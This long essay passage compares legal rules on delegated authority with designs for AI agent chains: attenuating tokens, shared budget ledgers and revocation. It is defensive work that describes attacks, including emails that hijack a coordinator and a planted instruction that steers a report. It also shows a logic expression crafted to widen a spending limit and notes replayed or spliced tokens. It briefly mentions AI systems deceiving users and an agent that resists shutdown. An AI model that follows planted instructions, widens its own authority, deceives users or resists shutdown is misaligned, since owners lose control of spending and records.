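Such records would miss limits that exist only in an agent's reading of its instructions, like the one the Marine commander thought he was under. An AI agent might take "be careful with the budget" as a ban on express delivery. The owner could therefore require any agent that declines a task to identify the instruction it is relying on and, if that instruction is unclear, to ask what it means. In Beirut, asking European Command a similar question before October could have revealed the disagreement about vehicles.

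Freezing a limit so that no one further down the chain can tighten it is useful for rules of conduct but dangerous for money and access. Petraeus froze the guidance on when troops could fire, but he did not give every platoon the same weapons. If the owner froze the £10,000 spending limit, a subagent paying one £1,200 invoice would have authority to spend the full £10,000. The owner could more safely freeze the definition of an emergency or the criteria for choosing a supplier, so that every subagent works from the same wording.

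Even then, agents need some freedom to react to new dangers. If the payment subagent notices that supplier B's bank details changed overnight, it should stop paying B immediately, even though the owner approved B and froze the list. It could then report the pause to the owner. For a suspected fraud, it would be better to keep the pause until someone has checked the account than to let it lapse after a day if the owner hasn't confirmed it, since the owner may be away.

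## Granting a power one does not hold

Added limits can leave the last agent in a chain with too little authority for its job. A different difficulty arises when that agent needs a permission that the agent above it should not have. The non-increase rule forbids the grant, and a short argument seems to justify this:

1. To give someone authority is to pass on authority one has.
2. No one can pass on what they lack.
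3. Therefore no one can give more authority than they have.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is false in many ordinary cases.

### Locke on legislatures

John Locke used the argument in the late seventeenth century to limit what governments may do. His *Second Treatise of Government* states that "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself", which closely resembles Ulpian's sentence about rights. Locke reasoned that a legislature has only the power that people gave up when they formed a society. Since nobody has arbitrary power over their own life, or over anyone else's life or property, people could not give a legislature that power, even collectively.

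Locke also held that a legislature may not hand the making of laws to anyone else, because the people granted it a power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". This applies the maxim that a delegate cannot delegate to a parliament. The argument above would not rule out such a transfer, since a legislature has the power to make laws and would be passing on no more than that.

So someone can have a power they cannot give to others, and can also give others a power they do not have.

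### Selling and giving away other people's property

Suppose a borrower pledges a watch worth £5,000 as security for a £2,000 loan and never repays it. The lender may sell the watch, and a buyer who pays £4,500 becomes its owner, even though the lender had only possession of the watch and a right to take the debt out of the price. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Rights of Transferee of Collateral*, such a sale gives the buyer all the debtor's rights in the goods and ends the lender's claim on them.

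The dealer in *Folkes v King* could also pass on a title he did not have, but he broke his instructions by selling so cheaply. The lender does nothing wrong by selling the watch, because the borrower agreed to a possible sale when pledging it.

A grandmother's will can similarly let her daughter live in a house for life and choose which grandchild inherits it afterwards. The daughter may not sell the house or leave it to a friend, but she can make her son Sam its owner by naming him in her own will. Lawyers call the daughter's right to choose a power of appointment. *Powers in Trust and Gifts Implied in Default of Appointment* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1911) defines a power as "an authority to deal with property apart from ownership".

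A defender of the first premise can reply that Sam's ownership came from his grandmother, and his mother only named him as the recipient. Likewise, the buyer's title to the watch came from the borrower, which is why the sale would not defeat the true owner's claim if the borrower had stolen the watch. In both cases, someone further back had everything that the last person received. That is correct, but a defender who says this gives up the claim that each giver must have what they give, since Sam's mother never owned the house.

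### Surgeons and presidents

In jobs and public offices, an appointee can hold a power that nobody further up the chain of appointment held. A hospital manager appoints surgeons but is not allowed to operate, and neither is the board that appointed the manager. The surgeon's authority comes from a regulator's licence, a post at the hospital and each patient's consent.

American voters choose a president, although they cannot veto a bill or command the army, individually or collectively. The president then appoints federal judges with the Senate's approval, which voters also cannot do.

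The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how this is possible in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Criminal laws impose duties, but many other laws confer powers, such as the power to make a will, sign a contract or decide a lawsuit. These laws specify who may do the act, how they must do it and what effect it has. A judge who has no right to a piece of land can still order someone to give it up. Hart called laws that confer powers "recipes for creating duties", though he admitted the phrase was slightly inaccurate.

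Someone who doesn't follow the rules for exercising a legal power usually commits no offence, but the attempt has no effect. For example, a will that needs two witnesses is void if it has only one. Likewise, if an AI subagent tries to grant a permission it has no power to grant, the grant should have no effect, whether the subagent was careless, hijacked or mistaken.

Hart noted an exception for courts. In his example, county courts could try claims to land only up to a certain value. If a judge exceeded the limit, the order still stood until a higher court set it aside, because disorder would follow if people could ignore any judgment they thought invalid. There is much less reason to honour an AI agent's invalid grant until someone reviews it. If the grant lets a subagent delete records, they may be gone by then.

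### Two versions of the rule

Given these cases, a ban on giving more authority than one has can be read in two ways. Under a "holding" version, a delegate may receive only permissions that the delegator also has, which is the familiar condition Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁. Under a "tracing" version, every grant must trace back to someone with the power to make it, but whoever makes the grant need not have the permissions.

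To put the tracing version in a form that software can check, let Gₖ be the set of acts that the kth agent may permit others to do. The conditions are

Aₖ ⊆ Gₖ₋₁ and Gₖ ⊆ Gₖ₋₁ for every k ≥ 1.

It follows that Aₖ ⊆ Gₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ G₀, so no agent below the first principal can receive a permission that the first principal could not grant. The holding version gives the same kind of guarantee. Here, however, an agent may have permissions that its delegator lacks, though it can never grant one that its delegator could not. The holding version is the special case in which Gₖ equals Aₖ if the agent may delegate, and is empty if it may not.

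Constitutions are less strict than these formulas. Voters can elect a president who appoints judges, even though they cannot appoint judges themselves, because the constitution defines the powers of each office separately. Software could do the same, but then comparing each grant with the one before it would no longer be enough to check a chain.

*Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019) describes an access-control framework in which the owner of a file can give someone access, the right to grant access, or the right to pass that right on. The framework ranks one permission as stronger than another if its holder can grant everything the other's holder can, and more.

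| Who makes the grant | Must they hold what they give? | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone selling their own car | Yes, because the buyer gets the seller's title | Holding |
| A lender selling a pledged watch | No, because the borrower agreed to a sale | Tracing |
| A solicitor engaging an auctioneer for a client | No, if the client authorised the appointment | Tracing |
| A commander issuing rules of engagement | No, because the rules govern what the troops may do | Tracing |
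| An AI agent under *DelegateGuard* or *AOS* | Yes | Holding |

Under rules of engagement, the acts a commander may authorise fall within those the commander above may authorise. This resembles the holding version, in which people can grant only powers they hold, but commanders need not be allowed to carry out the acts themselves. A colonel who may not fly a helicopter can order a pilot to fly one. The Secretary of Defense approves the use of force but, as a civilian, would normally lack a combatant's right to use it.

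Locke observed that a power of command can be large and yet narrow. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny, because the sergeant's power exists to preserve the army, and taking the soldier's money does not serve that purpose.

Recent designs for AI agents mostly use the holding version. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues write in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that "you can never delegate a permission you don't have". *DelegateGuard* checks that each new grant is no wider than its parent in purpose, kinds of data, operations, places where data may go and number of handovers left. In the contract example, the system would refuse to let the formatting agent send text to an outside web address, because the coordinating agent has no permission to do so.

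### A coordinator that assigns database work

Suppose the laboratory has a database of stored samples, and the owner wants the coordinator to organise a clean-up. One subagent will compare the records with the freezers' contents, another will correct errors and a third will delete duplicates. The coordinator also reads suppliers' emails, which might contain hidden instructions, so the owner doesn't want it to be able to change or delete records.

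| | Holding version | Tracing version |
|---|---|---|
| What the coordinator may do | read, correct, delete | read |
| What it may permit others to do | read, correct, delete | read, correct, delete |
| Checking subagent | read | read |
| Correcting subagent | read, correct | read, correct |
| Deleting subagent | read, delete | read, delete |

Under the holding version, the coordinator needs every permission that any of its subagents needs, so the more kinds of work it organises, the more damage it can do by itself. An attacker who took it over through an email could delete the samples' records directly. The holding version also makes duties harder to divide. If the owner wants one subagent to propose deletions and another to approve them, a coordinator that assigns both jobs must have both permissions.

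The tracing version does not give the coordinator the delete command. But an attacker who controlled the coordinator could still make it appoint a subagent that has the command and tell that subagent which records to delete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this danger, in which an agent without a permission sets up another agent to do the forbidden act. It can arise only where agents can start subagents.

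A surgeon would refuse a manager's order to remove a healthy kidney, which gives hospitals some protection against the equivalent problem. A deleting subagent that sees only the coordinator's message may have no reason to refuse. The tracing version therefore makes the laboratory safer only if something outside the coordinator's control limits what the coordinator can grant or instruct.

Several designs include such a control. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may be good at a task but poor at judging which other agents to trust with it. They suggest that an outside verifier could approve the permissions such an agent wants to pass on. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an orchestrator checks the permissions requested for a subagent against what the task needs and the behaviour the system allows. Bucci and colleagues include a proposal by Karp for a conventional program that keeps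 the passwords and keys, uses them on the AI agent's behalf and can block dangerous requests. They doubt that a language model could manage permissions.

The laboratory owner could write a short list of jobs, each with fixed permissions. The coordinator would choose a job and a time, and an ordinary program would start the subagent with settings the coordinator cannot edit. For example, the deleting subagent might be able to remove only records that the checking subagent had marked as duplicates, up to 50 a day, and only after a backup. Like the daughter choosing among the grandchildren, the coordinator would choose only from options the owner had set beforehand.

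### Granting a permission to oneself

An agent that can grant a permission to others may be able to grant it to itself. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) rejects the tracing version for this reason. SPKI identifies people by cryptographic keys, and anyone can create a new key, so a delegator barred from using a permission could grant it to a second key of their own. The designers saw no benefit in a ban that was so easy to avoid, so they let delegators use any permission they could delegate.

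In one example, the US Secretary of Defense has the right to delegate all access through a firewall. Each subordinate passes on part of that access, until an enlisted man can use one protocol. The Secretary could use every protocol himself, although he would probably never need to.

Property law treats a power differently if its holder can benefit from it. If the grandmother had let her daughter give the house to anyone, including the daughter herself, the daughter would almost own it, and American estate tax would generally count the house as hers. *Sec 310 General nature*, part of an old treatise on property law, similarly says that a power over land is not ownership, but that it is hard to argue that someone who may use the power for their own benefit has no interest in the land.

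*Constrained Delegation* (Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, 2002) showed that software can also restrict who receives a permission. In its example, an organisation hires a contractor to manage access to its confidential documents but does not want the contractor to read them. The organisation issues a certificate that sets rules for any chain of delegation. The chain must start with a particular group at the contractor, may continue through any number of the contractor's staff, and must end with a member of the organisation. Only the person at the end can open the documents. If nobody belongs to both bodies, the contractor's staff cannot give themselves access.

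Bandmann and colleagues proved that anyone who gets access under their system is at the end of a chain that satisfies every certificate above it. The proof assumes a central server that checks each delegation and knows who belongs to which group. Ellison's system was meant to work without such a server, which largely explains why the two teams reached opposite conclusions.

A laboratory that runs all its own agents can run a central check, so it can use the tracing version. But the check has to depend on something that agents cannot choose for themselves. If the coordinator could start a copy of itself and name it "deleting subagent", a rule about names would be useless. The owner could instead allow deletion only by subagents that the owner's program had started. Without such a control, the holding version is better because it would at least show that the coordinator can delete records.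 Leaving that permission off the list would give the owner false confidence.

### A subagent with credentials of its own

Suppose the university's computing department runs a database agent that can edit every laboratory's records, and the coordinator asks it to correct 12 sample labels. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the agent that started it, but a separate identity doesn't determine whose authority the database agent should use for the corrections.

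If an AI agent uses its own permissions instead of the requester's, anyone who can send it a request may be able to change any laboratory's records. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, and Bucci and colleagues illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice may read Bob's log file but not write to it. She asks a program that runs under Bob's identity to process some code and save the result under the log file's name. The program has Bob's permission to write there, so it overwrites the billing information in the log.

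If the database agent uses only the coordinator's authority, it cannot correct the labels, because the coordinator may only read them. A better arrangement is for the owner to approve the task separately. Let C be everything the database agent may do and T the acts that the owner has approved for this task. For this request, the database agent may do only what is in

C ∩ T.

The coordinator needs the power to assign T to the database agent, but it doesn't need permission to edit a label. The computing department, the source of C, can still refuse kinds of work it never agreed to do.

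*Overlaying Governance* comes close to this arrangement. Under its published rules, an agent may view a folder only if it has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may view the folder. An agent in the middle of the chain could therefore pass on the delegation without being able to view the folder itself. Yet the paper also calls for authority to narrow at every handover, so it doesn't fully adopt either version of the rule.

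### Authority from two principals

An agent may also work for two principals at once, for example if the laboratory shares an AI agent with a clinic that supplies patient samples. The effect depends on how the two principals divide the authority.

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes a separate grant | Anything that either grant covers | The laboratory lets it read test results, and the clinic lets it email patients |
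| Each limits the same grant | Only what both allow | The laboratory allows payments up to £1,200, but the clinic allows only £500 |
| Both must approve an act | Acts that neither could permit alone | Matching a sample to a patient's name |

When two principals grant permissions separately, the agent ends up with more authority than either gave it. The tracing version allows this because each permission traces back to someone who could grant it. But the agent could then email test results to patients, which neither principal approved.

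Bucci and colleagues want agents to be able to combine grants from different sources, since people often need to. They also describe a safeguard for organisations where an accidental combination could be serious. The system limits the agent to a set of permissions fixed when the job starts. People could still combine permissions on purpose, with a little extra effort.

Joint approval is harder to fit into the holding version, because neither principal has the permission they grant together. The laboratory has no right to learn a patient's name, and the clinic may not take research data from the laboratory. The laboratory and the clinic jointly hold the power to let an agent match the names to the data. Similarly, a company may require two directors to sign a cheque that neither could sign alone.

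Engineers have ways to represent this. Ellison and colleagues let a certificate name a group of keys and require, for example, any two of three to act together. *Overlaying Governance* includes grants that need approval from a set number of principals. The rule language it uses has no general way to count approvals, so the paper suggests having a trusted component check the approvals before the system records the grant.

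If the clinic withdraws its approval, the agent should stop matching names even if the laboratory wants it to continue, because the laboratory could not have permitted the work alone. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, the withdrawal should interrupt the agent even in the middle of a task. The agent should also need both principals' consent before it appoints a helper to match names. The laboratory's coordinator should not be able to supply the clinic's approval, even if it handles all the messages between the laboratory and the clinic.

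## Checking the rule with credentials

A limit on an AI agent protects the laboratory only if some program checks it before the agent acts. One way to set up this check is to involve a central server in every handover. When the purchasing subagent appoints a payment subagent, it could request a narrower token from the laboratory's authorisation server, which issues credentials on the owner's behalf. OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program act for a user of another program, already has a procedure for this called token exchange. The server has to respond at every handover, so work stops if it goes offline. The new token can also list the agents that handled the task earlier, but this record does not limit what any of them may do.

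*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting the server. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual, and it has no official standing. The current version is the second, dated 15 June 2026, and it expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it. Niyikiza has asked the IETF's OAuth group whether it considers the problem part of its work.

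### Narrowing a token without its issuer

Each agent signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check its signatures with the matching public key. The laboratory's server starts the chain by signing a root token for the coordinator. This token contains the coordinator's public key and lists the tools the coordinator may use. It also limits the details of each request, which for a payment are the supplier and the amount.

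The coordinator writes the purchasing subagent's token itself. It copies the tools the subagent needs, tightens the limits and chooses an expiry date no later than its own. It then adds the subagent's public key and a fingerprint of its own token, a short code that would change if anyone altered that token. Finally, it signs the result with its private key. The purchasing subagent repeats these steps for the payment subagent.

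| | Coordinator's token | Purchasing subagent's token | Payment subagent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | laboratory's server | coordinator | purchasing subagent |
| Suppliers | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| Largest single payment | £10,000 | £4,000 | £1,200 |
| Expires | 31 March | 15 March | 10 March |
| Handovers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Handovers allowed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fingerprint of | nothing | coordinator's token | purchasing subagent's token |

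The payment subagent cannot delegate further because the chain has used both of its allowed handovers. Agents may lower the limit on handovers but not raise it. Like Karp, Niyikiza warns that setting the limit too low encourages agents to reuse broad tokens instead of making narrow ones.

An agent may also pass on everything it has, for example to move a job to a new process. The first version of the draft, from March, included a separate token for delegating only, which let its holder grant a permission but not use it. The June version dropped that token.

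### Checking the whole chain

When the payment subagent asks the laboratory's payment service to pay supplier A £1,150, it sends all three tokens with the request. The payment service then works through these checks:

1. It checks the signature on the coordinator's token with the server's public key, which it already has.
2. It checks the signature on each later token with the public key in the token before it.
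3. It checks that each fingerprint matches the token before it.
4. It compares each token with the one before it, and looks for a new tool, a looser limit, a later expiry or a wrong count of handovers.
5. It compares the £1,150 payment with the limits in the last token.
6. It checks that the payment subagent signed this particular request within about the last 30 seconds.

The service refuses the payment if any check fails. It can do all this without contacting the laboratory's server.

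Checking only the last token would not be enough, because the purchasing subagent could put a genuine signature on a token that permits a £50,000 payment. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a similar Internet-Draft from September, also requires the verifier to check every link.

The fingerprints help prevent a payment from being attributed to the wrong project. Suppose the purchasing subagent holds two tokens with the same limits, one for the spring's reagents and one for a separate research project. Without fingerprints, someone could attach the payment subagent's token to the wrong one, and the payment would stay within every limit but appear to belong to the other project.

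The sixth check protects against copied tokens. The payment subagent has a copy of the coordinator's token, because it must present the whole chain, but it cannot use that token without the coordinator's private key. Someone who intercepted a signed request could still send it again a few seconds later, so for payments and other acts that are hard to undo, the draft requires the service to remember accepted requests and refuse repeats.

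Anyone who sees a token can read its limits and the structure of the chain, as Niyikiza noted in the March version. That could be awkward when outsiders check the credentials. If the laboratory's sales subagent shows a buyer a credential with a £3,000 minimum for the centrifuge, the buyer has little reason to offer more. The subagent would do better to agree a price before showing the credential.

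For years, programmers have had tokens whose permissions a holder can narrow. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft from September, points out a weakness in an older kind, called macaroons. Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key used to create it, so any of those services could forge one. The draft uses ordinary signatures instead and is intended to converge with Niyikiza's draft.

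### The theorem that delegation cannot amplify authority

Wei and Xiong prove a general result about designs of this kind. In their model, a grant includes a set C of permitted effects, such as paying supplier A, and a set O of obligations, such as getting a signature before paying. It also includes a set X of rules on which sources may settle details that the grant leaves open, and conditions Δ on when the grant is valid. A new grant, marked with a prime, is an attenuation of the old one if

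C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ.

A new grant cannot add permitted effects or remove obligations or rules. It is valid only when the old grant would be too.

The theorem says that if every handover is an attenuation, every grant in the chain is an attenuation of the root grant, and no checkpoint will permit an effect outside the root's set C₀. The proof extends the induction for the subset rule to the other parts of a grant. If the kth grant is an attenuation of the root, then

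Cₖ₊₁ ⊆ Cₖ ⊆ C₀ and O₀ ⊆ Oₖ ⊆ Oₖ₊₁,

and the same reasoning covers the rules and conditions, so the next grant is also an attenuation of the root. Since a checkpoint permits only effects in the grant an agent presents, everything it permits is in C₀.

The theorem assumes that the checkpoint verifies the signatures on grants and never treats ordinary data, such as an email or a web page, as a grant. It also assumes that every effect passes through a checkpoint that applies the right grant and refuses anything it does not recognise. Even if both hold, the theorem covers only what checkpoints permit. To conclude that nothing else happens, the laboratory also needs a complete list of the effects each tool can have.

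The second assumption is far from true on the open internet. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study by Huijun Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 remote servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI agents to other software. About 41% offered tools without checking who was calling, and narrowing a token has no effect at a server that doesn't check it. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

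Wei and Xiong say they "do not yet measure" how their design works in deployment. They describe a test by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, whose technical report presents a delegation scheme called cA2A. By Wei and Xiong's account, that team ran attenuation checks on 5,400 generated chains, and its software rejected replayed tokens and tokens spliced in from other chains. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop on the team's system.

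At that speed, checking the laboratory's two handovers would take less than half a millisecond, and checking nine would take about two milliseconds. A language model usually needs seconds to decide what to buy, so the delay is no reason to skip the checks. Tests on generated chains cannot measure how often working agents ask for too much, or how often owners set the wrong limits.

### Two subagents and one budget

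A chain can pass every check and still overspend. In Niyikiza's draft, a limit on the amount applies to each payment separately, and nothing in a token restricts how many payments an agent makes. The purchasing subagent could pay supplier A £4,000 on Monday and another £4,000 on Tuesday.

Giving each subagent a running total would fix that problem, but two purchasing subagents with £6,000 each could still together overspend the coordinator's £10,000. Both grants pass the subset check, and neither contains information about the other.

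The repair is a ledger that both subagents must use. Before each payment, the ledger checks the remaining budget and reserves the money.

| Event | Reserved | Paid | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work begins | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| The first subagent asks for £6,000 and the ledger reserves it | £6,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| The second subagent asks for £6,000 and the ledger refuses | £6,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
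| The first payment goes through | £0 | £6,000 | £4,000 |
| The second subagent asks for £4,000 and the ledger reserves it | £4,000 | £6,000 | £0 |

Let B be the budget, R the money reserved and P the money paid. The ledger accepts a request for an amount m only if

R + P + m ≤ B.

A completed payment moves money from R to P and leaves their sum unchanged, while a cancelled payment reduces R. So R + P never exceeds B, however many subagents share the budget. Wei and Xiong prove this for any pattern of delegation and timing, as long as the ledger checks and reserves in one indivisible step.

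If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the subagent may try again. Wei and Xiong give each intended payment an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries, so the service can recognise the second attempt. If nobody knows whether a payment succeeded, the ledger counts it as spent until someone finds out. When the payment service cannot reach the ledger, it refuses to pay.

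The coordinator could instead divide the budget in advance, giving one subagent £6,000 and the other £4,000. That is simpler, but if the first subagent needs only £2,000, the rest of its share goes unused even if the second runs out. Each subagent would also still need a running total.

Even a perfect ledger for one job does not limit what several jobs spend in total. An attacker who got the server to start five jobs with £10,000 each could spend £50,000 without exceeding any job's limit. Wei and Xiong therefore add a budget that covers all the principal's jobs.

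Using the ledger removes part of the tokens' advantage. A service can still check a request to read a catalogue without contacting anyone, but it has to consult shared records before it spends money. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since a laboratory can tolerate a delayed order more easily than an overspent budget.

### Deciding which limit is narrower

All services that check a chain must agree on which limits are narrower than others. If one service treats "laboratory supplies" as part of "reagents" and another does the opposite, an agent could widen its authority by choosing where to present its token.

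Niyikiza's draft defines nine basic kinds of limit and rules for comparing them. A range must fit inside the range above it, a list of permitted values may only lose entries, and a list of forbidden values may only gain them. The verifier rejects any comparison the rules don't cover.

One of these rejections shows that a limit can easily look narrower than it is. Suppose the coordinator may pay only suppliers A, B and C, and tries to appoint a subagent that may pay "any supplier except C". That wording would let the subagent pay supplier D, which the coordinator itself may not pay.

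The March version of the draft also allowed limits in the form of short logical expressions, which were riskier to compare. Niyikiza gave an example in which the original condition is

amount < 10000

and the next agent changes it to

(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000.

The new condition lets any amount under a million pass because "||" means "or", even though it starts with the old condition and appears to add to it. The March version blocked this trick with strict rules on brackets. The June version removed such expressions from the basic set and requires anyone who adds a new kind of limit to supply a reliable way to compare it. The comparison method may reject some narrower grants, but it must never accept a wider one.

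This caution makes delegation less flexible. Once a token limits any detail of a request, the request must include exactly the details listed in the token. If the root token lists only the supplier and the amount, the coordinator cannot later restrict delivery speed. To allow that restriction, the owner has to include delivery speed in the root token, even if only to permit any value.

Work to confirm the comparison rules continues. In March, Niyikiza reported that an automated search had found no counterexample among cases with up to eight limits and eight values. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the rules for larger cases.

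Limits can also disappear when an agent's request passes between systems. Wei and Xiong show that if the receiving system cannot express a restriction and the translation leaves it out, that system permits more than the sender intended. An outside payment company that cannot record "only before 10 March" should refuse the grant, as Niyikiza's draft requires when a verifier meets an unfamiliar kind of limit.

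### Expiry, revocation and wider grants

Expiry needs no messages, because no token can outlast the one above it. When the coordinator's token expires, every token below it has expired too.

Revocation is harder because a service that works offline receives no notice when the owner changes their mind. Niyikiza leaves revoking individual tokens out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes instead. If the owner dismisses the coordinator ten minutes into a one-hour token, the coordinator and its subagents may be able to spend for another 50 minutes. With a token that lasts until 31 March, they might be able to spend for weeks.

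The laboratory could issue root tokens that last an hour and renew them for as long as the owner wants the work to continue. To dismiss the coordinator, the server would stop renewing its token. The coordinator would need to contact the server once an hour instead of at every handover, though it would also have to keep giving its subagents new tokens. Purchases would stop if the server were down for much longer than an hour.

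A list of cancelled tokens would work faster if the payment service checked it before paying. Each request includes the whole chain, so the service could find the coordinator's cancelled token and reject every agent below it, including agents the owner has never heard of. Wei and Xiong number the versions of each grant for a similar purpose. Once the owner revokes a grant, the ledger rejects new reservations under the old number. This adds little work because the payment service already has to check the budget in the ledger. Neither method can recall information that an agent has already disclosed.

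An agent that needs more authority must ask someone who can grant it, much as a military commander sends a request up to whoever set the limit. If an invoice comes to £1,300, the purchasing subagent, whose own limit is £4,000, can write the payment subagent a new token. Nobody in the chain can add supplier D, so the coordinator would need a new root token from the server, which should issue one only with the owner's approval.

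Wei and Xiong want agents to look for a way to do the job within their existing authority before they ask for more. In their example, a user wants an assistant to summarise expense receipts and send the summary to a manager. The assistant could summarise the receipts on the user's device or send them to an outside service, which its authority does not cover. It should offer the local method first. If it proposes the outside service, it should tell the user that the service would see the receipts.

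A request in this form is much easier to judge than a box asking for "additional permissions". Wei and Xiong also suggest counting the approvals a user has to give per completed task, to show when a system asks too often. They would still require fresh human approval before issuing a grant for acts that nobody can practically reverse, including disclosures and many payments. One approval for a month's orders would probably be enough for a laboratory that buys gloves every week.

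### Refusing an act or undoing it later

The purchasing subagent can write a token that purports to let the payment subagent edit the accounts, but the token has no effect because the accounting system rejects the chain. A court reaches a similar conclusion about a sale by someone with no title, but only after the buyer has paid, so it has to decide who bears the loss. When software blocks an act beforehand, there is usually no loss to divide.

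Courts have the advantage when the written limit is wrong, because a judge can hear evidence about what the parties meant. A verifier applies the token as written, so if the owner meant £10,000 but typed £100,000, it will enforce £100,000. It will also accept root tokens from an attacker who has stolen the server's signing key.

The laboratory will therefore still need refunds and sometimes lawyers. The signed chain should help because it shows which key approved each handover. It doesn't show which person or company controlled that key, so the laboratory has to record that itself.

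### Misuse within the permitted scope

The payment subagent may pay supplier A up to £1,200 before 10 March. If it pays £1,150 for the wrong reagent, the payment service has no grounds to reject the payment. The subagent could also pay one invoice twice by treating it as two purchases, and the ledger will not reveal the duplicate unless the budget runs out. Niyikiza lists such misuse among the threats that tokens do not address, and recommends limiting how often an agent can act, keeping logs and monitoring its behaviour.

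An outsider can exploit the same freedom. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that has permission to send a report to Alice and then reads a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob. The checkpoint blocks the message to Bob. But if the grant had named both Alice and Bob, the outsider could have used the planted instruction to choose which of them received the report. Their theorem limits the effects an agent can cause but does not determine which permitted effects happen.

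Narrower grants leave an attacker less to exploit. A token to pay supplier A exactly £1,150 for one invoice is hard to misuse. However, whoever writes the token must already know the supplier and the price, and the owner appointed a purchasing subagent to find those out. The subagent needs some freedom to choose, and an attacker can influence its choice.

Narrowing a grant can itself be misuse. If a planted email leads the coordinator to remove suppliers A and C from every grant it makes, all the orders will go to supplier B, perhaps at inflated prices. The chain is still valid because each token is narrower than the one above it.

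A token also depends on the tool to interpret it correctly. The payment subagent's token names supplier A, and the payment service looks up the supplier's bank account in the laboratory's records. If a thief has changed the account number there, the service will send the money to the thief. Every signature will be genuine and every limit intact, and the laboratory may not discover the theft until supplier A asks why it hasn't been paid.

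## What the human rules rely on that AI agents lack

A human clerk knows before sending money that carelessly paying a thief could get them fired, while a payment subagent has nothing to lose by making the same mistake. The older rules on authority assume people who can accept duties, suffer for breaking them, protect their reputations and refuse orders. Software can do none of these things by default, so designers have to find substitutes.

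### Duties and penalties

In law, a person becomes an agent only by agreeing to act for the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a user does not need an AI agent's agreement to start it. A human agent who agrees also accepts the risk of having to pay for mistakes. In their example, a principal lets an agent spend up to $100 on overnight delivery, and the agent spends $150. The agent owes the principal the extra $50 unless the instructions reasonably implied permission to spend it.

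An AI agent has no money to repay the $50, and the threat of debt would not make it more careful. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could build an agent that valued having its own money. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that such an agent would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

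Penalties may also target the wrong fault. Kolt observes that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. Fixing a purchasing subagent that misreads a catalogue requires a better model or clearer instructions, not a fine. However, researchers have also found AI systems that deceive their users.

The people behind the software can still accept duties and pay for breaking them. If an outside company operates the purchasing subagent, it can agree by contract to compensate the laboratory for bad orders. If the laboratory runs the subagent itself, the owner has nobody to sue and has to rely on limits that software enforces.

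### Reputation

A broker who cheats one shipowner may struggle to find another client. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to have reputations too, based on signed statements from earlier clients about particular kinds of work. A law firm could then look for an agent with good references for translating legal documents. Agents without a record would have low spending caps and closer supervision. If an agent's reputation score suddenly fell, the system would cancel its credentials throughout the chain.

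They acknowledge several ways to abuse such a system. An agent could earn a high score by accepting only easy jobs, a fraudster could create many false identities to manipulate the ratings, and a competitor could report failures that never happened. A provider can also replace the model behind an agent's name overnight, whereas a broker is the same person from one year to the next. A useful record would therefore need to identify the model version. It should also count towards the reputation of the company that runs the agent, because that company has future sales to lose.

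### Refusing an order

People at work refuse orders less often than one might hope. Management researchers call the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically a "zone of indifference". According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set this zone for current AI models, which comply unless a request clearly breaks a rule. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can pass through every agent because it is not serious enough for any of them to question.

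Rank can make this worse, since studies of aviation found that large differences in authority discourage junior staff from voicing concerns. An AI agent's tendency to please whoever instructs it may have the same effect. A subagent may also lack the information it needs to object, since an attacker can split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should stop and ask when a request is technically allowed but doubtful in context, though not so often that people start approving requests without thinking.

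### Can a program be an agent in law?

Under comment e to section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, which Kolt quotes, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against it.

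Some of that scholarship favours applying agency law directly. John Fischer argued in 1997 that when a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer has since pointed out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and sometimes to act against their instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

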